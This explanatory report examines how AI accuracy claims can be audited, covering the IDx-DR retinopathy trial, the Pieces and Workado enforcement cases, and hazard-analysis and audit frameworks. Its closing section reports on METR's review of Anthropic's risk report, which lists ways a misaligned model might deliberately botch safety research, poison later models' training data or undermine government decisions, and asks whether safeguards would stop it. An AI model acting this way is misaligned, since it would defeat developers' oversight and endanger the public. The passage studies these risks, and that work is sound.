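Certified photographers then photographed each patient again with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina for swelling. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the new photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's result. These grades were the reference standard. The software's maker paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

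The trial measured sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears).

| | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than 556 ÷ 621 because the researchers corrected for the extra high-risk patients they recruited partway through the study.

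Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate is above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The formal test required only strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would have about an even chance of scoring above 85% in such a trial. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease, more than four times as many as it had, to put the whole interval above 85%. The evidence on specificity is stronger, since its whole interval is above the target.

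An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider photographs behind the reference standard, the novice photographers, and a less selected group of patients. A buyer who saw only the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 cases, when it actually missed 13.

Most of the missed cases were relatively mild. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. These figures are more closely tied to vision loss than overall sensitivity is, but they come from few patients. Flagging all 16 of the most advanced cases is compatible with missing up to 17% of such cases over the long run.

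### When a positive result is correct

A patient who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in two populations.

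| | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 200 × 0.872 = 174 | 100 × 0.872 = 87 |
| False positives | 800 × 0.093 = 74 | 900 × 0.093 = 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 174 ÷ 248 = 70% | 87 ÷ 171 = 51% |
| Missed cases | 26 | 13 |

The software is equally accurate in both populations, but in the second almost half of the referrals are unnecessary. If a region has only 100 specialist appointments and fills them with patients who tested positive, the specialists will see about 70 people with the disease in the first population and 51 in the second. However, the software misses fewer cases in the second population because fewer people there have the disease.

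In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct, partly because it included extra high-risk patients. Of the 500 people recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (about 19%) had the disease, so 70% is a better estimate of the share of positive results that would be correct in clinics like those in the trial.

The figure is probably lower in some clinics. In October 2026, a doctor at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported that AI cameras in 20 of its clinics had done just over 4,000 examinations, 18% of them positive (Bonavitacola, 2026, *AAO 2026*). If those cameras are as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial, about 11% of the patients have the disease and 54% of the positive results are correct.

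Sensitivity and specificity can also change from place to place. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that, among 758 Polish patients, IDx-DR flagged 141 of the 142 who needed referral, but also 191 who didn't. Its specificity was about 69%, and only 42% of its positive results were correct, although the disease was about as common as it was among the trial's ordinary recruits. Part of the difference may come from the reference standard, which was set by the consensus of a group of eye doctors instead of by the Wisconsin reading centre.

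### Patients who get no result

The software rejects photographs that are too poor to judge. In the 2018 trial, it gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a reference grade (96.1%). In the Boston clinics, the figure was 72%. At a German diabetes hospital, only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) got a result, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026).

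The German hospital did not use eye drops to widen patients' pupils, whereas nearly a quarter of patients in the American trial needed drops to get a result. It also didn't let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected. Its patients were ill enough to be in hospital, and some had already been treated for retinopathy, which would put them outside the test's intended use in the United States. Patients with a result were 46 on average, while those without one were over 60, and many of them had cataracts or small pupils.

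Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital and show how much depends on what happens to people without a result. Of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, the software flagged 165, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. Three different figures follow from these counts:

- The software flagged 90% of the patients with the disease who got a result (165 of 183).
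- It flagged 53% of all patients with the disease (165 of 313).
- If the hospital refers everyone without a result, 94% of patients with the disease get a referral (295 of 313).

The FDA's summary requires clinics to retest or refer patients without a result, so the third figure is the best guide to safety if clinics follow the instructions. That rule also increases the workload, because 900 of the 1,716 patients would need a specialist and the software would save fewer than half of the examinations. An audit should therefore check what clinics do with unusable photographs as well as how the software reads good ones.

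### From a referral to preserved sight

A correct referral prevents blindness only if the patient sees a specialist, gets treatment and responds to it. Researchers have measured the early steps fairly well.

The ACCESS trial (*Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024*) randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to the usual advice to see an eye doctor. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that everyone in the AI group completed the screening. According to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, 22% of the usual-care group did. The research team included someone from the maker of IDx-DR, but the company's interest could hardly explain a gap this wide. The participants were younger than the 2018 authorisation covers, and adults may behave differently.

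Two African trials measured whether people referred after eye screening went to see a specialist. In Tanzania, 2,378 people at 24 hospitals had either AI-supported or standard screening. Among those whose retinopathy called for referral, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group (LSHTM, 2026, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*). Those who went took 10.9 days on average in the AI group and 36.9 in the standard group. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) reports that attendance in the Rwandan trial was 51.5% with AI-supported screening and 39.6% without it.

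The software's accuracy may have had little to do with these gains. In Tanzania, patients in the AI group got their results at once and talked them over with a health worker in person, while the others got a phone call weeks later. A human expert who graded the photographs on the spot might have done as well, but clinics there don't have enough experts to try it.

Attendance at follow-up appointments can matter more than the test's accuracy. Suppose IDx-DR screens 200 people with retinopathy and flags 174 of them. If 36% of those flagged attend, 63 people see a specialist. A perfect test would flag all 200, but if only 18% attended, 36 would see a specialist.

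Attendance in these trials is still a proxy for preserved sight. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of AI screening on vision loss as "not known" and uses a model to estimate it. The model predicted that 1,535 of every 100,000 patients would lose vision within five years with AI screening, about 6% fewer than the 1,625 predicted with examinations by eye specialists. A trial would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, which helps explain why researchers count appointments instead.

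Such models depend on assumptions about patients' behaviour. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025) found that most economic studies assumed equal follow-up after AI and human screening, or left follow-up out. The African trials suggest that assuming equal follow-up underrates AI screening, at least where results normally take weeks.

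The best evidence for the last steps comes from screening without AI. *Save our Sight (SOS)* reports that the UK began a national programme in 2003 and that by 2010 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, though better diabetes care may have contributed. Treatment should work equally well whether a person or an AI detects the disease, but the UK screens more than 80% of eligible people each year and has hospitals to treat them. AI screening in a clinic without a specialist nearby may detect the same disease but save much less sight.

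### Who chose the thresholds

The company's researchers designed the trial with advice from the FDA on what to measure and how to test it. The published paper and the FDA's summary both say the 85% and 82.5% targets reflect expected enrolment and "regulatory requirements". Neither derives them from the number of people who would lose their sight at a given level of accuracy.

A rival system, AEYE-DS, does essentially the same job but had different targets, which Innolitics lists as sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%. A product with 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have met those targets but missed IDx-DR's 85% target for sensitivity. Both systems beat both sets of targets, so the difference did not affect either decision, but it suggests that 85% is not a natural boundary between safe and unsafe.

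The FDA explained why it could accept some errors. A false positive leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. A false negative may delay treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings offer more chances to find it. The FDA also noted that patients should keep seeing an eye specialist as usual.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, patients may not return for another screening. The FDA's own case for the device was that many don't see a specialist, and when it announced the authorisation, an official said that about half of people with diabetes skip their yearly visit (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). Second, repeating the test may not help much until the disease gets worse. In a separate study for the FDA, 24 patients were each imaged ten times, and 23 got the same answer every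 time. With software this consistent, a missed patient whose disease has not changed will probably be missed again next year, so two screenings would probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases (0.128 × 0.128) expected if misses were independent. The FDA's argument therefore depends on patients returning after the disease has become easier to detect but before it has damaged their sight.

A threshold for sight-threatening disease would have been more closely tied to the harm. The company could have promised, for example, to miss no more than 5% of such cases. Proving that with 95% confidence would take about 95 patients with sight-threatening disease if the software missed one of them, but the trial had only 38.

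Unlike New York's bias audits and the DNA standard, the thresholds still committed the company to a test that it could fail, in the setting where it meant to sell the product. The product also compares well with existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same kind of reference standard.

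### Updates and missed cases after release

The FDA requires makers of these systems to have a protocol that describes which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers must file a new submission with the agency before selling a system with such a change.

For later versions, the company has gathered more evidence when the change was larger. For an update cleared in 2021, it submitted software checks and a usability study but no new clinical data (Innolitics). For version 2.3, it ran the new software on the records of 850 participants from the original trial. Sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, while the share of patients who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. For a successor with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, the company ran a new trial at eight clinics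 with publicly registered endpoints (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024).

Reusing the old images is a sensible way to compare two versions, because any difference in results must come from the software. But it can't show how well the new version works on different patients or on photos taken less carefully, and the test becomes easier to pass if developers have already studied the images.

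Much less is known about mistakes after release. The FDA's record for this whole type of device, which covers three manufacturers, lists one adverse event report, from 2025. It concerns glaucoma and raised eye pressure, which IDx-DR is not meant to detect. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, so a single report is poor evidence that mistakes are rare. A patient whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until their sight deteriorates, and even then may not connect the deterioration to the test.

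*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports that experts regraded photographs from a sample of 4,537 patients at 45 sites that used another retinopathy system. To find patients whose disease IDx-DR missed, American clinics could similarly ask specialists to examine a random sample of those it had cleared. If the software works as it did in its trial, the specialists should find missed disease in about 34 of every 1,000 cleared patients where 20% of those screened have the disease, and in about 15 where 10% do.

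## Turning an advertised error rate into an auditable criterion

The maker of IDx-DR fixed its accuracy thresholds before its trial, with advice from the FDA. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, devised its own measure of accuracy and advertised a rate of less than one severe error in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that the figure was probably wrong. A hospital would have needed much more information to check it, and even more to estimate how many patients such errors might injure.

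### The Texas settlement

Software that writes summaries can "hallucinate", or produce false or misleading statements. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces put its "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, so a hospital could not tell from them how a critical error differs from a severe one.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. In 2024 Pieces signed an agreement with the state that involved no fine. The company denied any wrongdoing and defended its error rate. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which, according to Pieces, neither mentions the safety of its products nor offers evidence of a risk to the public.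 Paxton's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so outsiders have little evidence for judging who was right.

For five years, Pieces must disclose how it defines and calculates any such metrics it uses in its marketing. It must also warn current and new customers of any use of its products that it knows could do harm, and submit to compliance monitoring. It could ask to end the agreement after one year. None of the reported terms sets a maximum error rate or requires an independent test.

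Pieces fairly pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries. That made it more important for Pieces to explain its own method. Two years later, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing the risks of such summaries as limited.

### A detector tested on the wrong text

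An advertised rate can also come from a real test and still mislead. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, on which the company had never tested the tool.

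The students had published results for other kinds of text, and these were much worse.

| What the figure measures | Text tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as Workado advertised it | Academic | 98.3% |
| Share of all texts classified correctly | Non-academic | 74.5% at best |
| Share of AI-written texts flagged | Non-academic | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This was a mistake, because the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all texts classified correctly, which was as high as 74.5%. The 53.2% is the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI texts it correctly identified. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool correctly identified about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 −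 53.2 = 95.8), whereas a coin toss would get half of them right.

The figure that matters depends on the harm. The complaint warns of students wrongly accused of cheating, and that risk depends on how often the tool flags human writing as AI-written. For a marketer checking whether AI-written copy will pass as human, a tool that misses nearly half of AI texts is close to useless. The FTC was still right that Workado had no relevant evidence for its 98% claim.

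The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC has since proposed applying similar reasoning to AI companies generally, in a draft policy statement from July 2026 that DiResta (2026) summarises in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. Under the draft, a wrong answer is not deceptive in itself, but a company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are.

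Most of the agency's recent AI cases have involved cruder claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, as DiResta recounts. A claim like that can be disproved without statistics, but an error rate is harder to check because the same software can have many error rates, depending on what counts as an error and where people use it.

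### From operating conditions to safety requirements

Khlaaf proposes a method that would supply much of the missing detail. It begins with the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. For a driverless car, these include road type and weather. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems with five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and the organisation's assets.

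The assessors list the hazards that combinations of these headings could create. They rate every hazard for severity, from catastrophic to minor, and for frequency, from frequent to improbable. They then choose risk-reduction measures, which become safety requirements, and rate the hazards again. They repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. A company that used one language model to summarise hospital notes and to write advertisements would have to assess it twice.

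One of Khlaaf's examples is software that classifies photographs of skin as showing cancer or not.

| Field | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data don't properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Somebody uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application and user | Human health; end user |
| Part of the system | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
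| Potential effect | The classifier misses more cancers or calls them benign |
| Risk rating | 2B, meaning critical and probable |

The hazard exists from the day the developer trains the model, but patients are at risk only once somebody uses it on skin types that are poorly represented in the training data. A single accuracy figure can hide the model's worse performance on those skin types. If the classifier catches 95% of cancers in 900 patients with light skin and 60% in 100 patients with dark skin, it catches 91.5% overall, and the developer could truthfully advertise that figure.

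Khlaaf leaves the column for remedies blank. One possible safety requirement would bar the software from calling a mark benign on any skin tone for which tests haven't shown that it catches at least 90% of cancers. That would prevent many false reassurances, but patients with dark skin would get no result and might wait longer for a diagnosis. The assessors would have to add this possible delay as a new hazard, which is why the method repeats.

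Some assessors would choose 1B instead of 2B, because Khlaaf's scale reserves "catastrophic" for outcomes that include death, and a missed melanoma can kill. Khlaaf gives no calculation behind "probable" and acknowledges that estimating such likelihoods for AI is an unsolved problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The table is useful for finding hazards that a developer has overlooked, but an auditor should treat its letters as judgements rather than measurements.

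Khlaaf doubts a popular alternative, failure modes and effects analysis, for the same reason. In this technique, engineers list how each part of a machine can fail. It was developed for hardware that wears out at random and at known rates, while a software flaw causes the same failure whenever certain conditions arise. Bednarczyk and colleagues have nonetheless adapted it to AI summaries of patient records. Khlaaf's criticism applies most strongly to the failure rates, so a hospital could still benefit from a careful list of the ways a summary can go wrong.

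### Accurate summaries that hurt patients

Khlaaf also argues that a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe. For example, a driverless car's makers might require it to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force someone else driving legally to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that gets into the correct lane by forcing such a driver to brake harder than that meets only the first requirement.

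Hospital summaries have a similar problem. Suppose a doctor pastes last month's medicine list into a patient's notes, and the list includes a blood thinner the patient has since stopped taking. A faithful summary of the notes will repeat the mistake. A physician who compares the summary with the notes will find no hallucination, but the patient may get the drug and bleed. One safety requirement would be that the software takes current medicines from the hospital's prescribing system and marks any conflict with the notes.

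### What 1 in 100,000 would take to prove

To test an error rate like the one Pieces advertised, an auditor would first have to describe where it applies. The definitions and numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative, except for the figures Pieces published. The operational design domain could be daily summaries for adults on general medical wards, written in English from one named record system, for doctors who can open the full record. The vendor would make no claim about children or intensive care until somebody had tested the software for those uses.

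A severe error could be defined as any false statement or omission that might cause death, lasting injury or a longer hospital stay if a doctor relied on the summary alone. The definition includes omissions because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no hallucination. Two doctors independent of the vendor would judge each suspected error separately, and a third would settle disagreements. The vendor should publish how often the first two disagree, because if one calls 40 of 100 suspected errors severe and the other only 10, the error rate depends mostly on which doctor is judging.

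By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support a claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000. If the auditor finds one such error, the number needed rises to about 474,000. The sample should include only one summary per hospital stay, since the software may repeat the same wrong allergy every morning for a week. Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one full-time doctor.

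Pieces avoids most of this work by having a second AI do the first check. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picks summaries at random, and an "adversarial" AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects the errors.

This is a sensible way to search for such rare errors, but the result depends on how many the second AI misses. Suppose it checks a million summaries and flags 2,000, and physicians confirm 4 severe errors. If it misses nothing, the 95% upper bound is about 9.2 errors per million, just under the advertised limit of 10. If it catches only half of the severe errors, the bound doubles to about 18 and the evidence no longer supports the claim.

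The company could estimate the second AI's catch rate by planting errors. If it flags 285 of 300, or 95%, the upper bound becomes about 9.6 per million, still within the limit. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A wrong dose stands out more than an invented diagnosis that fits the patient's age and symptoms, and if the two AIs had similar training, the second may not flag a diagnosis that the first invented. Physicians should therefore also read a random sample of the summaries that the second AI cleared, though only a very large sample is likely to contain a severe error.

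Lower rates quickly become harder to prove. When it announced its millionth summary, Pieces Technologies said it was "on track" for a severe hallucination rate below one in a million. Even if physicians had checked all of the first million summaries and found no severe hallucinations, that would only have supported a claim of fewer than about three per million. A company can fairly make such a forecast, but buyers shouldn't read it as a measured result.

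### From severe errors to injured patients

A severe error injures a patient only if the doctor doesn't notice it and then does something harmful because of it, or fails to do something necessary. The expected number of injuries is:

injuries = summaries × severe error rate × share of errors that doctors miss × share of missed errors that injure

The table applies this to a million summaries, again with invented shares.

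| Severe errors | Share that doctors miss | Share of missed errors that injure | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same advertised error rate, but the second has 80 times as many injuries. The third row has ten times as many severe errors as the second but fewer injuries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors. Those errors would most probably cause no injuries at the first row's shares and about 22 at the second row's.

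The terms may also affect one another. As errors become rarer, doctors may stop checking summaries against the full record. If a vendor cuts its severe error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the share of those errors that doctors miss rises from 20% to 80%, injuries fall 25-fold rather than the 100-fold that the error rate alone would suggest.

A hospital could measure the share of errors that doctors miss by giving them realistic practice cases, some with planted errors. The doctors should have used the software for months, because new users are probably more careful. To learn how often a missed error injures someone, the hospital would have to follow up every confirmed error and find out what the doctor did next. Few hospitals would have enough cases to draw conclusions, so the vendor would need to pool cases across hospitals.

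Even Khlaaf's frequency ratings depend on what the assessors count. In one example, "occasional" means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or a hazard that "will occur several times". A rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries is far too low to qualify by the first definition, but it would produce about 54 errors in 5.4 million summaries, which would qualify by the second. A vendor and a hospital regulator could both apply the scale honestly and reach different ratings.

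### The parts of a usable criterion

The Pieces and Workado cases suggest that a criterion needs a definition customers can check, evidence from conditions like theirs, and a link to harm. Workado had a claim and a measure, but its evidence came from conditions that differed from its customers'. Pieces advertised a threshold but didn't define it in a way that let hospitals check it. Neither company tied its figure to evidence about injuries or false accusations. The table fills in these gaps for the hospital software.

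| Part | Illustrative version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error |
| Conditions | Adults on general wards, one named record system, one version of the software |
| Hazard | A summary gives a doctor a wrong or incomplete account of a drug, allergy or diagnosis |
| Measure | Severe errors that outside doctors confirm, divided by summaries sampled and corrected for errors that the screening AI misses |
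| Threshold | The 95% upper bound is below 1 in 100,000 |
| Link to harm | A test of how many planted errors doctors miss, and a follow-up of every confirmed error |
| Monitoring | A monthly count across all hospitals, with an alarm at 10 severe errors |
| Consequence | After an alarm, the vendor warns every hospital within two days and withdraws the claim until it has found the cause |

Linking errors to harm is the most expensive part and the easiest to leave out, since the auditor can reach a verdict without it. But without that link, the hospital would know only how often the text is wrong and couldn't judge whether 1 in 100,000 is the right threshold. If experienced doctors catch nearly every planted error, a laxer limit might be acceptable, and the money needed to prove that the system meets a stricter one might do more good elsewhere.

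The consequence of an alarm has to be fixed in advance for the same reason as the threshold. Once an alarm occurs, a vendor with a large contract at stake will easily find reasons to call it a fluke.

### Two ways to organise the check

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. The criteria must be public and clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. Auditors need standard training and accreditation, and at least some results must be published. The audited company may pay the fee if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

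The auditor can test the system directly or check evidence that the company has gathered. For the hospital software, a direct test would mean hiring doctors to read a fresh sample of summaries, while an indirect one would mean inspecting the vendor's review records. According to the framework, indirect checks can be more efficient for companies with their own audit teams, but direct ones may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor of a 1-in-100,000 claim could reasonably do both, checking the vendor's records for the full count and planting errors to test the screening AI.

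However, a criterion audit takes its criteria from the law or standard, so it can produce a clear result that isn't useful. If the standard were the reported terms of the Texas agreement, the auditor would check whether Pieces had disclosed its definitions and methods. The company could pass even if one summary in 1,000 contained a severe error, as long as it honestly disclosed how it had counted errors. The framework's developers have used it for New York's bias audits, so they have practical experience with the method but also a stake in it.

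Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer "assurance" to auditing. Their assessors examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as the system's results. They can start before release, and they recommend improvements. They interview everyone from managers and developers to end users and the people affected, then grade each stage against a list of good practices. From such interviews, assessors might learn that doctors on night shifts never open the full record, which counting errors in the summaries would not show.

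The researchers tried their framework on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They did not test whether better processes lead to better results, relying instead on what they call a "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system behaves. The premise is plausible, but PwC's clean report on Facebook's privacy controls shows that good procedures on paper can coexist with serious failures. A longer study could compare organisations' grades with the harms their systems later cause.

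Assurance and criterion audits suit different stages. A vendor that wants to know why its software reports nonexistent allergies would learn more from assurance, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on an advertised error rate needs the yes-or-no answer a criterion audit gives.

### Watching the rate after release

A sound test result can go out of date if the vendor updates the model, or if a hospital changes its record system or starts using the software on a children's ward. The criterion should name the software version and conditions of use, and a change in either should prompt a new test or at least an explanation of why the old result still applies.

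A single hospital can hardly monitor such a rare error. If it produces 2,000 summaries a week, the advertised limit allows about one severe error a year. Even if the rate became ten times worse, the hospital would have only one error every five weeks, and it would have to notice each one.

Pooling the data works much better. Suppose the vendor's hospitals together produce 500,000 summaries a month, and a screening AI checks every one. At the limit of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would expect 5 severe errors a month. An alarm set to go off at 10 errors would do so by chance about one month in 31. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off in slightly more than half of all months, so the vendor would probably learn of the change within a month or two. A lower threshold would catch increases sooner but cause more false alarms.

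The vendor could also count minor errors, such as a wrong admission date, which are more common and would reveal a change sooner. It would first have to show that severe errors tend to increase when minor ones do, because an update could easily reduce spelling mistakes while introducing a rare but dangerous confusion between two drugs.

### If companies stop making promises

Strict rules about advertised claims could leave buyers with less information than before, because a company that faces penalties for an inaccurate claim may stop making claims. Workado can comply with its order by never advertising an accuracy rate again, and Pieces has to explain its metrics only if it uses them in marketing. According to DiResta, the FTC's proposed policy would also let a company lower customers' expectations by clearly and conspicuously disclosing that its system has other priorities.

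A large buyer, such as a hospital group, can refuse to consider any vendor that won't state an error rate, and can put the rate, its definition and the consequences of missing it into the contract. A student who uses a free AI detector has no such bargaining power. For uses that can seriously injure people, regulators can require a claim before a product goes on sale, as the FDA did with IDx-DR's intended use. Regulators would also need to set a minimum standard, because otherwise a vendor could claim a rate of one severe error in ten summaries, meet it, and still comply.

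### Harms that develop over months

Some harms would be hard to fit into a criterion like the one for hospital summaries. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that audits often test a chatbot with single prompts and no memory, whereas a personalised system adapts to its user over many conversations. Cha cites suicides after prolonged chatbot use as extreme cases that such tests may miss. Some milder harms depend on the person. Someone may at first enjoy food recommendations from their own culture and later feel stereotyped by them, while another person from the same background may never mind.

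A good result on 300,000 separate prompts is weak evidence about how someone will be affected by using a chatbot for six months. Auditors could partly solve this by counting users instead of replies. If they followed 3,000 consenting users for six months and none suffered a specified serious harm, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar users would suffer it in that time. They would also need a comparison group, because some people become seriously distressed whether or not they use a chatbot.

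That approach works less well for the food recommendations, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Cha suggests letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation, explain why if they wish, and see how others have described similar experiences. But people who differ from the users a system was built for may have to do most of this work and reveal more about themselves. Cha accepts that such disagreements "resist clean measurement". The paper argues a position and doesn't test its proposals, so it is unclear how many people would use them.

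A provider could still promise, for example, to act on or answer 95% of such reports within a week. An auditor could check that easily, but the check would only show whether the provider responds to its users. The number of reports would be a poor measure of harm, since a provider could reduce it by hiding the report button.

### Audits in place of stronger remedies

Another objection is that audits may replace stronger measures, such as banning a use, requiring a licence or making companies pay for injuries. A legislator who has required an audit can say the problem is under control. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a related danger, the "regress of mistrust", in which the public has to trust auditors instead of companies, and then needs someone to audit the auditors.

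Recent American policy gives the objection some support. The FTC had barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, on the theory that people would use it to write fake ones. In December 2025 the agency cancelled that order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation. DiResta calls this a "dual approach", in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do but continues to pursue false claims about them. Under such a policy, a company that truthfully advertises a harmful product faces less risk of enforcement than one that exaggerates the accuracy of a harmless product.

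Accuracy would have been irrelevant to the main concern of the original order banning Rytr's tool, because a tool that writes convincing reviews is also good at writing fake ones. Whether the ban was justified is a separate question. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued in a dissent that a tool should not be illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know its customers would break the law.

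Auditing and stronger remedies can also support each other. If severe errors in the hospital software's monthly count had tripled and the vendor had told nobody, an injured patient's lawyer would have much better evidence than an advertisement. But it is dangerous to audit a system before anyone has decided whether its use is acceptable. A regulator should first decide whether doctors may treat patients on the basis of an AI summary alone, and only then debate how many severe errors to allow.

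## Outside review of a frontier developer's claim that risk is low

An auditor with enough summaries and doctors could count the severe errors in Pieces' software, but nobody can use counting to estimate how often AI models cause catastrophes by working against their developers, because no such catastrophe has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged the risk of such a catastrophe to be low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that judgement in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

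### What Anthropic claimed

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. METR reviewed the part on whether a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose, poison the training data of later models or undermine decisions in a major government.

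Anthropic splits the risk into factors much like those in Srivastava's product. It considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
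| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

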